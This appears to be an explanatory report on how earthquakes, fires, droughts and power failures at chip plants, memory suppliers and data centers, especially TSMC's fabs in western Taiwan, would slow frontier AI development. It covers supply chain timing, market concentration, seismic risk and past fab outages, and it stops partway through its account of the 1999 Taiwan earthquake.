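# How regional disasters at chip plants and data centers would affect the frontier AI race

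## How can a local disaster affect AI development?

Modern AI systems run on specialised computer chips, and companies need very large numbers of them to build more capable systems. Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of these chips, mostly in Taiwan, and many of them end up in a small number of very large data centers. An earthquake, flood, fire or long power cut at one of these sites can therefore slow AI development on the other side of the world. The effects, and which companies feel them, depend mainly on whether the disaster strikes a chip factory or a data center.

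A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Compute is the computing capacity the company uses to develop, train and run its models. Because chips differ greatly in performance, analysts measure total capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. A regional shock is a disaster that stops or destroys chip plants, suppliers or data centers in one area.

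### From design to data center

Nvidia, which sells about half of all AI chips, began shipping its Vera Rubin platform in volume in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Nvidia has named many of the firms that help to make it, so it is a convenient accelerator to follow. (An accelerator is the finished AI chip, processor and memory together.)

Design comes first. Engineers decide what the chip should do, work out its logic, and use software to turn that logic into a physical layout. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank IAPS, estimates that this takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip. Nvidia's Rubin took about three years from the start of development to production, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ‘Revolutionary’ Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*. OpenAI took nine months to get its Jalapeño chip from initial design to the handover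 of finished files to the manufacturer, which it believes is a record, according to Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Engineers design a chip for one particular manufacturing process, using data that the manufacturer supplies, so a customer whose usual factory burned down would have to redo part of the design before a competitor could make the chip.

The factory is a fab, a plant that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Machines in the fab coat each wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern of ultraviolet light onto it through a stencil-like photomask, and then etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The printing step is called lithography. The finest patterns require EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light and machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. TSMC makes Vera Rubin's chips in its 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer generations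 (the numbers are names for successive processes), and chips from the newest generations are called leading-edge chips. A 3-nanometer wafer needs some 30 to 35 rounds of EUV printing, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter. Between rounds, the fab deposits new layers, polishes, cleans and inspects, so the whole process takes hundreds of steps. SemiAnalysis estimates that a wafer takes about three months at 5 nanometers and considerably longer at 3. A leading-edge fab therefore always holds at least three months' worth of unfinished wafers, and a single day's disruption can spoil work that began months earlier.

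AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor to feed it data quickly. TrendForce (2024), a market research firm, put the time from starting a wafer to final packaging at more than six months, so the memory may have to enter production before the processor does.

TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one working accelerator through advanced packaging, mainly with a method called CoWoS. Testing the processor wafer and cutting it into individual chips takes one to four weeks. Packaging, final assembly and final tests take about eight more. These times come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components, which assumes that a wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the accelerator ships. Another Epoch AI analysis estimates that the processor is made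 roughly 16 weeks before shipment, so these times are approximate. Production also depends on smaller suppliers such as Kinsus, in Taoyuan, Taiwan, which makes the substrates on which the packages sit. Under a November 2026 agreement, Kinsus will expand its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Even though it has Nvidia's backing and is expanding at an existing campus, it aims to have that capacity only in the third quarter of 2028.

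The last steps are to build the accelerators into servers, which Foxconn and other companies do for Nvidia, and to install the servers in a data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that a chip enters use one to two quarters after it is sold. Experienced operators can be faster. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Ordinary buyers are slower. Futurum (2026) surveyed 824 decision-makers and found that 61.8% needed four months or more to get from buying a cluster to using it in production.

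Added together, these times suggest that a blank wafer takes at least a little over five months to become a shipped accelerator, and perhaps eight to eleven to become a working one. Vera Rubin's history roughly fits this estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* reports that Nvidia confirmed production in January 2026 and had samples out in February. Volume shipments followed between late July and October. The wait grows during shortages. In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had seen lead times of more than 12 months, and that natural disasters could extend them again.

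### Installed stock and new supply

New supply is the AI chips made and delivered in a given period, and the installed stock is the chips already running in data centers. A disaster at a chip plant reduces new supply but leaves the installed stock running, while a disaster at a data center immediately reduces the installed stock.

If TSMC's fabs stopped tomorrow but its packaging plants survived, AI developers would keep all the chips they were already running. Wafers that had already left the fabs would still be packaged, so accelerators would keep shipping for about ten weeks, and data centers would keep bringing new machines online for some months after that. Inventories would extend this a little. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost, while the goods it sold in the quarter just ended had cost about $17 billion. That is a bit more than a quarter's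 supply, but less in practice, because $8.8 billion of the inventory was only partly built and another $3.8 billion was raw materials.

A local disaster would harm AI development by slowing the growth of computing capacity, which has been very fast. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year before. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. By the end of 2025, the world had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. Of these, about 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were probably in operation. At that rate of growth, a full year without new supply, which is an extreme case, would leave developers with only the compute they started with, about a third of what they would otherwise have had by the end of the year. Their existing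 chips would stay useful for a good while. Epoch AI found that, for leading chip designs, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

The effect also depends on which plant stops. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its leading-edge wafers, with the rest going into phones and other products. If a disaster destroyed part of the wafer output, AI companies could in principle outbid phone makers for what was left, but if they lost a packaging or memory plant, there would be almost no other buyers to outbid. The slack in wafer supply may have shrunk since 2025. In August 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declined to name one worst bottleneck and said "our entire supply chain is challenged", SiliconANGLE reported; he expected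 shortages to last at least until the end of the company's 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. An accelerator is useless with a part missing, so a disaster at a fairly obscure supplier can also hold up production.

A disaster at a data center causes an immediate loss, but a much more local one than a disaster at a chip plant. TSMC keeps making chips and most developers are unaffected, while the site's tenants lose part of their computing capacity that same day. A grid failure across a region full of data centers would spread the loss over more developers. If only the power or cooling has failed, the chips can run again once it is restored. If fire or water has ruined them, the developer has to rent compute elsewhere or buy replacements from new supply, which other buyers are already waiting for. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's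 operating AI compute at the end of 2025, but most of the rest is presumably in use by others and would be expensive to rent.

### What developers use compute for

A developer that has lost compute, or has less than it planned on, must decide which of its three main uses of compute to cut back. Experiments are test runs in which researchers try out ideas, usually at a smaller scale. Training runs, as used here, are the large final runs that produce a model for release. Inference means running finished models to answer users.

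OpenAI is the developer whose division of compute is known best. In 2025, about half of its compute went to research and training and half to inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The share for research was larger in 2024. Most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers.

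Experiments look like the easiest thing for a developer short of chips to cut. They can wait, customers don't notice, and there are enough of them to free a lot of chips for a flagship training run already under way. But developers use experiments to learn what to put into their next model, so cutting them would hurt later models. Cutting inference instead would protect future models but turn away paying users, whose money pays for the chips. A developer could cut access for free users first, or give everyone a smaller model, before it cut access for business customers.

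If a developer splits its compute evenly between research and inference and loses a quarter of the total, fully maintaining service to users would halve its research compute. Protecting research instead would mean turning away half of its usage, and OpenAI, for example, has around a billion users. Most developers would presumably cut both. But at a company unwilling to reduce service, even a moderate loss of compute can mean a severe cut to research, so the share of compute lost is a poor guide to how much progress is lost.

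### Who is in the race

As of December 2026, five American companies make up most of the frontier: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta (through Meta Superintelligence Labs) and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI and now part of SpaceX. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Meta is spending heavily to catch up. Epoch AI's estimates of compute at the end of 2025 range from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI.

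Frontier AI developers get their compute in different ways, so the same disaster could affect them differently. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips and share them between their frontier divisions and the rest of their business. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX uses its data centers and also rents them out, including to competitors. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceXAI's two big sites in Memphis, so a fire there could hurt Anthropic more than SpaceX.

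The five have much more in common in where their chips are made. Nvidia named Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX among the early recipients of Vera Rubin, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs the Trainium chips that Anthropic partly relies on, but TSMC makes both, as well as Nvidia's chips.

Chinese developers are the other competitors. DeepSeek, the best known, publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that such models were not too far behind in quality. China also has its own AI chips from Huawei, which come through a separate manufacturing chain, so a disaster at TSMC would affect Chinese developers less directly than American ones.

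### Three outcomes to judge

A regional shock could change the AI race in three respects, and they need not move together.

One way a local disaster can affect AI development is by slowing the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time. The frontier slows if the best model arrives later than it otherwise would have, no matter who builds it. The natural unit for this effect is months of delay.

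A local disaster can also change the order of developers. A fire at the main site of the fourth-placed company might push it down to sixth without delaying the frontier. A long stoppage at TSMC could delay everybody by a similar amount and barely change the ranking, although companies with large stocks of chips or firm claims on the remaining supply would suffer less. The order matters for safety if some developers are more safety-focused than others. A safety-focused developer accepts more cost or delay to prevent harm, judging by its commitments, its conduct and outside assessments.

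The last is racing, which means cutting safety work or accepting more risk to reach a capability before a rival does. Even the direction of this effect is uncertain. A developer that has just lost ground may skip tests to catch up, and one that is short of compute may take it from safety research first. But a leader whose rivals have stalled can be more careful if it wants to be. A shock that delayed the best models by half a year might still be a loss for safety if the wrong company came out ahead or if everyone spent the following year hurrying.

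## Where are AI chips made, and what hazards do those places face?

A local disaster can set back the whole field only if it hits one of a few places. TSMC runs nearly all of its leading-edge fabs and advanced packaging plants along the west coast of Taiwan, within about 250 kilometers of one another. Most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. The machines that print the chips come from the Netherlands, with crucial parts from Germany and California, and Japan supplies many of the materials. Western Taiwan is the most worrying because it has the largest share of production, as well as active faults, an isolated power grid and a water supply that depends on seasonal rain.

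### The chain, stage by stage

The table's shares for packaging, memory, lithography and silicon wafers come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, which measured how much of each stage of the AI supply chain the leading firms control. The share for leading-edge fabs comes from Epoch AI. "Time to replace" means the time to build equivalent capacity from scratch, but repairing a damaged plant is usually much faster. The replacement time for fabs comes from a manufacturer, and the others are rough estimates.

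| Stage | Who dominates | Main sites | Time to replace | Main local hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC, about 90% | Tainan, Hsinchu, Kaohsiung; older generations in Taichung | 2–3 years | Earthquake, drought, power failure |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi, Tainan | 1–2 years | Earthquake, power failure |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57%; Samsung and Micron have the rest | Icheon, Cheongju and Pyeongtaek in South Korea; Micron in Taichung and Hiroshima | 2–3 years | Fire and power failure in South Korea; earthquake at Micron's sites |
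| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Veldhoven; Zeiss optics in Oberkochen; light sources in San Diego | Several years | Fire; earthquake and wildfire in San Diego |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms, 90%; Japan's Shin-Etsu and Sumco lead | Fukushima and Saga prefectures, among others | 2–3 years | Earthquake |
| Photoresists (the light-sensitive chemicals) | Japanese firms, most of the supply | Several Japanese prefectures | A year or more, including customers' tests | Earthquake, chemical fire |

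C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. More spending does little to speed up construction. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, but Wei expected almost no extra output from that investment that year and only a little in 2027. Few existing plants could replace lost output. The OECD's *The chip landscape* counted 48 fabs that can make advanced logic chips (processors with features smaller than 20 nanometers), and many of those cannot make chips of the 5-nanometer generation, which requires EUV machines.

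Packaging capacity is easier to add. Epoch AI's benchmarks put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If a disaster destroyed a plant that packaged 15,000 wafers a month, TSMC could in theory replace that capacity in about six months at the same pace. But TSMC had ordered the equipment for this growth long in advance, and any machines used to replace a lost plant would not be available for expansion. A second fab location also helps least with packaging. At the time of Wei's remarks, even the wafers that TSMC made in Arizona had to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to Stratechery.

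Memory is the one major stage of chip production that mostly avoids the worst earthquake zones. SK Hynix and Samsung make their memory in the centre and north-west of South Korea, where strong earthquakes are rare, so a fire or power failure is more likely than an earthquake to stop production. Micron's plants are more exposed to earthquakes, but Micron is the smallest of the three suppliers. A long stoppage at SK Hynix alone would be very serious, because it would remove more than half of the world's supply and the other two suppliers have little spare capacity.

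### How concentrated is each stage?

Akimitsu compares the stages with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which competition authorities use when they judge mergers. To calculate it, one squares each firm's market share in percent and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging contributes 90² = 8,100 on its own. Akimitsu leaves out the smaller firms' squared shares, so 8,100 is a lower bound, but a single rival with the other 10% would add only 100.

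On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, EUV lithography scores the maximum of 10,000 because ASML has a monopoly. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, which is consistent with market shares of 57%, 22% and 21% (3,249 + 484 + 441). Companies at the other end of the supply chain face far more competition. Cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of AI models scores about 1,150, although the latter figure comes from a single platform, OpenRouter.

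The index is only a partial guide to disaster risk because it counts firms, not buildings. TSMC packages chips at several sites, so a fire at one of them would remove much less than 90% of the world's capacity. But two of the three memory suppliers are South Korean and together have nearly 80% of the market, so an event that affected all of South Korea would do more harm than one would expect from memory's score of 4,174.

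Gallium, a metal used in some chips, has the highest score among the minerals. Akimitsu calculates 9,804 for it because China produces about 99% of the supply. That makes an export ban a real threat, but the score is even less relevant to regional disasters. China recovers gallium at a number of alumina refineries, and no single earthquake or flood could stop them all.

A note to Akimitsu's table of chip-making stages describes all of its figures as 2025 market data, but some are older. The claim that Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge logic production comes from a 2021 source, and Statista dates the same figure, for chips below 10 nanometers, to 2019. Only Taiwan and South Korea had fabs making such chips that year, according to IC Insights' *Wafer Capacity by Feature Size Shows Rapid Growth at < 10nm* (2019). The United States has since gained some.

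Newer estimates of Taiwan's share depend heavily on which chips count as advanced. In September 2025, the OECD put Taiwan's monthly capacity for logic below 20 nanometers at 1.55 million wafers (converted to the older 8-inch size), against 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. Taiwan's share of this category is therefore at most 56%. But AI accelerators need logic in the narrower 3-to-5-nanometer range, and Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of it. TSMC makes a little of that in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably somewhat below 90%. The older 92% figure is still roughly right for AI chips, but it would badly overstate Taiwan's share of advanced processors in general.

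Akimitsu also attributes 86% of AI accelerators to one firm, evidently Nvidia. That number comes from analysts' estimates, which may leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, so Nvidia's true share is probably lower. The monopoly figure for EUV machines comes from 2021 and 2022 sources, but nobody has broken that monopoly since.

### Different designers, the same foundry

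TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so a developer that rents TPUs or Trainium chips to depend less on Nvidia gets almost no protection against a disaster in Taiwan. Renting them does protect the developer against Nvidia's prices, design faults and choice of customers.

Competing AI chips come from the same few manufacturing generations. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use TSMC's 4N or 4NP process, a refinement of its 5-nanometer generation. Epoch AI lists Google's sixth-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 at 5 nanometers, and Google's seventh-generation TPU at 3. Nvidia's newer Rubin uses both the 5- and 3-nanometer generations. TSMC's main site for both is Fab 18, a group of buildings in the science park at Tainan, so competing chips may well be made in neighbouring buildings. Nearly all of them then need packaging from TSMC and memory from the same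 three suppliers.

Making chips in a truly different location would mean using a different manufacturer, such as Samsung or Intel. Stratechery points out that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, so a developer or chip designer would have to pay for this protection long before a disaster. Few want to do that while TSMC's chips are better.

### Machines and materials

Losing a fab would reduce chip production sooner than a fire at ASML's works in Veldhoven, even though the supply chain is most concentrated at ASML. The fab's output would stop the same day, and the wafers inside might be ruined. After a fire at ASML, fabs would keep using the EUV machines they already have, so chip production would hardly change at first.

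The first real effect of losing ASML would be slower expansion, because new fabs would stand partly empty. If leading-edge capacity would otherwise have grown by 20% in a year, a full year without new machines would eventually leave output about 17% below plan, even with every existing production line still running. Chip buyers would feel the shortfall late, because a fab needs its machines many months before it reaches full output. They would have time to prepare but few ways to do so.

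A shortage of spare parts would cause trouble sooner. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 times a second, and a curved mirror gathers the light. Tin gradually dirties the mirror, so technicians have to replace it periodically, and the device that produces the droplets also wears out. ASML makes light sources in San Diego, and Zeiss makes the optics in southern Germany. If either site stopped for long, fabs would use up their spares and might then strip some machines for parts to keep others running. Output would decline over months, and how fast would depend mainly on how many spares the fabs and ASML hold.

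A fab uses up its materials sooner than it wears out its machines. Many photoresists keep for only months, which limits how much a fab can stockpile. Before switching to another brand, a manufacturer has to test the new chemical, because a small difference can ruin the pattern on the wafer.

These materials cost very little compared with the finished chip, but a shortage of them can still stop production. Akimitsu explains why using the example of gallium, and the same reasoning applies to photoresists. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. With a share of 1%, even a doubling of the price adds only about 1% to the cost of a chip, which any buyer of AI chips would gladly pay. But a fab that cannot get photoresist cannot print wafers.

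Japan also has a high earthquake risk. Its government estimated in December 2025 that a major earthquake directly beneath the Tokyo region had about a 70% chance of happening within 30 years, according to *調查報告*, a 2026 report by Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan, on earthquake planning. Such an earthquake would not damage every supplier, because Shin-Etsu and Sumco have large wafer plants well away from Tokyo, in Fukushima and Saga prefectures, although Fukushima has severe earthquakes of its own.

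### Earthquakes in western Taiwan

The head of the government's Seismological Center told the Taipei Times (2024) that about 70% of Taiwan's earthquakes occur in the eastern half of the main island. The chip plants are in the west, but this only partly protects them, because the western faults are often shallow and close to the cities and science parks. A moderate earthquake nearby can shake a fab harder than a large one out at sea.

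The most useful earthquake probabilities come from the Taiwan Earthquake Model, a project led by the seismologist Ma Kuo-fong. Chen's *Earthquake researchers mark 10 years of center* reports that south-western Taiwan, which includes Tainan, has about a 60% chance of a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, apparently within 30 years. Ma told a government meeting in December 2017 that northern Taiwan had a 29% chance of one over 30 years. In central Taiwan, the Tachia-Changhua fault system is the most likely to produce such an earthquake and the Chelungpu fault the least likely, presumably because the Chelungpu fault broke in 1999.

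Shorter periods are more relevant to the AI race than 30 years. If the risk were the same every year, 60% over 30 years would mean about 3% a year, or 14% over five years. The northern figure would mean about 1% a year, or nearly 6% over five years. The risk is not constant, because strain builds up on a fault after each earthquake, but these numbers are the right order of magnitude.

These figures are also uncertain. The south-western figure probably dates from the model's first version, around 2015. *Probabilistic seismic hazard assessment for Taiwan* describes a 2025 update, which adds earthquakes that break several faults at once and revises the estimates of how fast the faults move. For each fault, seismologists most need to know how often it breaks and when it last did. Experts told the Control Yuan that Taiwan lacks the people and money to excavate and date enough faults to find out.

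Earthquake risk is also politically sensitive. In 2022 Taiwan's weather bureau said that three or four faults beneath the plain around Chiayi and Tainan were high-risk, but declined to give details for fear of causing panic (Chen and Liu, 2022, *High-risk faults lie beneath Chianan*). According to the Control Yuan's notes of its meeting with experts, a senior official once asked for lower risk figures to attract investment.

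The Control Yuan's report includes an official list of active faults that cross each science park or run close to it. Matched with what TSMC does at each site, it looks like this:

| Science park | TSMC's main activity there | Active fault on the official list |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | Research; 2-nanometer wafers | Hsincheng fault |
| Longtan | Packaging | Hukou fault, within 1 kilometer |
| Zhunan | Packaging | Hsincheng fault, within 1 kilometer |
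| Taichung | Older wafer generations; packaging | None |
| Chiayi | New packaging plants | None |
| Tainan | 5- and 3-nanometer wafers; packaging | None |
| Kaohsiung (Nanzih) | 2-nanometer wafers | None |

Two of the five packaging sites are within a kilometer of a known active fault, but the Tainan fabs, which matter most for today's AI chips, are not. The ground is therefore less likely to tear open under those fabs, but shaking can do serious damage tens of kilometers from a fault. An industrial park in Xinshi, one of the districts that the Tainan science park covers, is within a kilometer of the Sinhua fault.

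The list may also be incomplete. The experts told the Control Yuan that TSMC once considered building at Qiaotou, near Kaohsiung, but gave up the site when scientists found that the Youchang fault ran through it. The official list gives a different fault for that park and doesn't mention Youchang. Many of the unmapped or poorly mapped faults lie under plains or don't reach the surface, and much of western Taiwan's industry is on plains.

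Taiwan's building rules do not fully reflect its earthquake hazard. The Control Yuan found that the national design code makes no special allowance for strong shaking near 13 of Taiwan's 36 recognised active faults, most of them in the west. Ma warned in March 2025 that building designs around Tainan and Chiayi fell far short of the estimated hazard.

TSMC holds its buildings to a stricter earthquake standard than the law requires. After an earthquake in 2016, the company asked academics to assess its Tainan site and learned that buildings which met the legal standard could still suffer losses. According to the experts, it then raised its own standard from intensity 4 to intensity 5 on Taiwan's scale of shaking. This account is second-hand and covers only the buildings, not the machines inside, which are much more delicate.

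### Water and power

Western Taiwan gets most of its rain between May and October, during the early summer rainy season and from typhoons. The rivers are short and steep, so much of the water soon runs into the sea, and cities and fabs depend on reservoirs for the rest of the year. Hsinchu relies mainly on the two Baoshan reservoirs, and Tainan on Tsengwen and Nanhua. If no typhoon brings heavy rain one summer, the reservoirs can be very low by the following spring, as they were in 2021.

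A drought is easier to manage than an earthquake because it gives months of warning. The government can cut off irrigation for farmers first, and fabs can recycle more of their water or bring it in by truck. So although water shortages are fairly common in western Taiwan, one that shuts leading-edge fabs for months is unlikely. An earthquake that broke a main pipeline could be worse for a fab than a drought, because it would cut off the water without notice.

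Electricity is a harder problem. Taiwan generates roughly half of its electricity from gas, nearly all of which arrives by ship in liquid form. It stores enough gas for about 11 days. A typhoon that keeps tankers out for a few days should not matter much, but serious damage to an import terminal could force the government to ration power among fabs, other factories and households. Taiwan also cannot import electricity, because it has no power lines to other countries.

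A sudden blackout is more likely than a gas shortage, and usually much shorter. Even a brief one can ruin wafers that are inside machines. Backup generators protect people and the most sensitive equipment, but they generally cannot keep a whole fab in production. Because Taiwan's grid covers the entire island, a large enough failure could stop both Hsinchu and Tainan. A single earthquake is less likely to stop both, because they are about 200 kilometers apart. Operators would normally restore power within hours or days, so the typical result is spoiled wafers and a slow restart.

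### From shaking to a long stoppage

The chance of losing the Tainan fabs is lower than the 60% chance of a strong earthquake in the south-west, because fabs often stop only briefly. *Quake jolts Chiayi, more to come* (Lin and Hetherington, 2025) reports that TSMC and its smaller competitor UMC temporarily halted operations after a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in January 2025, although nobody reported damage or injuries. Fabs routinely evacuate staff and check the machines, and such stoppages hardly affect the yearly supply of AI chips.

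An earthquake causes a long stoppage only if it is close enough to shake the fab severely and the damage is too great for a quick repair. The annual chance of a long stoppage is therefore the annual chance of the earthquake, multiplied by the chance that it shakes the fab severely, multiplied by the chance that severe shaking does that much damage.

Seismologists can estimate the first of these numbers and, with more work, the second. Outsiders mostly have to guess the third. One of Taiwan's official scenarios, for a magnitude 6.9 earthquake on the Hsincheng fault, which crosses the Hsinchu park, projects 9,860 collapsed buildings and 1,565 casualties. The scenarios also cover roads, water, electricity and communications, but they don't estimate how long fabs would be out of action.

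The fractions in this example are invented, but they illustrate the range of possible risk. Suppose the annual chance of an earthquake in the south-west is 3%, one in four such earthquakes shakes the Tainan fabs severely, and one in five of those stops most production for more than three months. The annual chance of a long stoppage would then be 0.15%, or between 4% and 5% over 30 years. If both fractions were one half, the chance would be 0.75% a year and about 20% over 30 years. Both 30-year figures are well below the 60% chance of the earthquake itself, but they are not negligible for a site on which nearly every frontier developer depends. Other sites and hazards would add to the risk.

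The length of a stoppage would depend mostly on what broke. Crews can replace pipes and cracked quartz parts and realign machines within weeks if they have spares. They could not replace a large number of wrecked EUV machines that quickly, because ASML delivers only around 50 a year to the entire industry, and Tainan alone probably has more than that. If an earthquake destroyed most of them, TSMC would have to wait for new machines even if its buildings were ready, and each machine sent to Tainan would leave one fewer for new fabs elsewhere.

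## What have past disasters done to chip production?

Most disasters at chip plants have stopped production for only a few days. A few have stopped it for months, mainly by wrecking machines or filling a clean room with smoke. No earthquake, fire or storm has destroyed a group of leading-edge plants, so any estimate of the worst case for AI has to be based on milder events and older plants.

### How a fab fails

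A chip plant's building usually survives an earthquake, but its contents are far more delicate. A lithography machine has to place each layer of a chip on the layer below to within a few nanometers, so a tiny shift can put it out of use until engineers realign it. Strong shaking can also move heavy machines across the floor. TrendForce reported that after the Hualien earthquake of April 2024, UMC staff had to reposition machines, deal with damaged wafers and replace quartz tubes.

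Quartz parts break in nearly every large earthquake. Fabs heat batches of wafers on quartz racks, called boats, inside quartz tubes. Quartz tolerates the heat and adds almost no impurities, but it is brittle. After Taiwan's 1999 earthquake, UMC (1999) set aside NT$300 million to replace furnace tubes and other materials. *Taiwan quake damages key quartz tubes at fabs* (Liu and Wang, 2025) describes the same kind of damage at several plants. Spares could run short if many fabs needed them at the same time.

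The clean room is another weak point. Fans push filtered air through it to keep dust off the wafers, and if the power fails, particles settle on wafers and machines. A fire is much worse, because smoke carries soot and corrosive gases to machines far from the flames, and sprinklers can soak areas the fire didn't reach. Staff then have to clean the room and test everything in it before they can trust any of the wafers.

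A stopped fab can lose wafers even if nothing breaks. Some steps must follow one another within hours because a freshly cleaned surface reacts with air, so a wafer that waits too long may be useless. Other damage appears only when the finished chips are tested. 권 and 황 (2026) reported in *TSMC 日 구마모토 강진 여파…삼성·SK 공급망도 촉각* that a wafer usually takes four to five months to become a finished product. They quoted a professor who was more concerned about an earthquake-hit fab's yield, the share of its chips that work, than about when it restarts. A company can therefore announce full production well before its customers know how much they have lost.

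It helps to count losses in days of normal output. Suppose that a stoppage and slow restart cost a fab S days of production, that a wafer normally takes T days to pass through the fab, and that the disaster ruins a fraction f of the unfinished wafers. The total loss L is then:

L = S + f × T

A fab making 5-nanometer chips holds about three months' worth of unfinished wafers, so if a disaster ruined them all, the fab would lose about three months of output even if every machine restarted the next morning.

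An earthquake late on March 16, 2022 stopped the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes many of the world's car chips. According to Renesas, the factory reached about half of its capacity on March 23 and full capacity on March 26, three days later than planned because some machines had failed. Renesas (2022) put the total loss at about two weeks of production. The stoppage itself probably accounted for six to eight days of that loss, depending on how early the restart began, and ruined wafers for the other six to eight. If a wafer took 90 days to make, Renesas lost 7% to 9% of the wafers in the factory.

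After a disaster, companies often report what share of their machines is running again. This share can overstate production, because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps. A fab with 90% of its machines working may still produce nothing if the other 10% includes every machine for one of those steps.

### The main cases

In this table, day 0 is the day of the disaster.

| Event and plant | Main damage | First restart | Full output | Reported loss | Price effect |
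|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, 1999 (TSMC, Hsinchu) | Power cut; quartz parts | By day 5 | 90% on day 8 | At UMC, about 25% of a month's revenue | Memory prices rose sharply |
| Tohoku earthquake, 2011 (Renesas, Naka) | Machines, fittings, a nearby substation | Day 82 | About day 200, for shipments | No wafer count | Shortage of car chips |
| Hualien earthquake, 2024 (TSMC) | A few machines; unfinished wafers | Same day | About 3 days | NT$3 billion | Small at most |
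| Tainan earthquake, January 2025 (TSMC) | Unfinished wafers | Within days | A few days | NT$5.3 billion; perhaps 10,000–20,000 wafers | None visible |
| Yilan earthquake, December 2025 (several firms) | Quartz parts; unfinished wafers | Within days | Roughly 2–5 days expected | Perhaps tens of billions of NT dollars | Unclear; memory was already scarce |
| Kumamoto earthquake, 2026 (TSMC) | No major damage reported | Day 1, in stages | Day 6 | No figure | Unknown |
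| Kumamoto earthquake, 2026 (Sony) | No detailed account | Day 7 | 2–3 weeks | No figure | Unknown |
| Fire, 2013 (SK Hynix, Wuxi) | Clean room and machines | Day 3, in the undamaged part | About 4 months | Quarterly revenue fell 18% | Spot memory prices rose by about a fifth within days |
| Fire, 2021 (Renesas, Naka) | 23 machines; clean room | Day 29 | Day 97 | No wafer count | Worsened a shortage of car chips |
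| Fire, 2022 (ASML, Berlin) | Part of a components plant | Within days, for most products | Later for EUV parts | No significant loss of machines | None visible |
| Texas freeze, 2021 (Samsung, Austin) | Loss of power and other utilities | Within weeks | About 6 weeks | About 71,000 wafers | Worsened a general shortage |
| Taiwan drought, 2021 (TSMC) | None | No stoppage | No stoppage | Higher water costs | None visible |
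| Hurricane Helene, 2024 (Spruce Pine quartz mines) | Roads and power lines | About 2 weeks | Some weeks | No known loss at fabs | None visible for chips |

The size of a disaster is a poor guide to how long a fab stops. The magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Yilan caused no lost production at TSMC's most advanced fabs, while the Naka plant took 97 days to recover from a fire that started in one machine. Every plant that needed months to recover had lost a working clean room or equipment that it had to replace or thoroughly repair.

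### Taiwan's earthquakes

The 1999 earthquake struck central Taiwan, about 100 kilometers from the science park at Hsinchu, which then had 28 fabs. Its worst effect there was the power cut. Standby power allowed TSMC (1999) to shut down its machines in an orderly way, but production needed grid power. On day 3 TSMC was getting a quarter of its usual electricity, according to Semiconductor Digest. When full power returned on day 5, output was at 20% of normal, and it reached 90% on day 8. UMC (1999) expected to need three days of inspection and maintenance after its power returned. UMC's monthly revenue fell 25%, equal to about a week's output.

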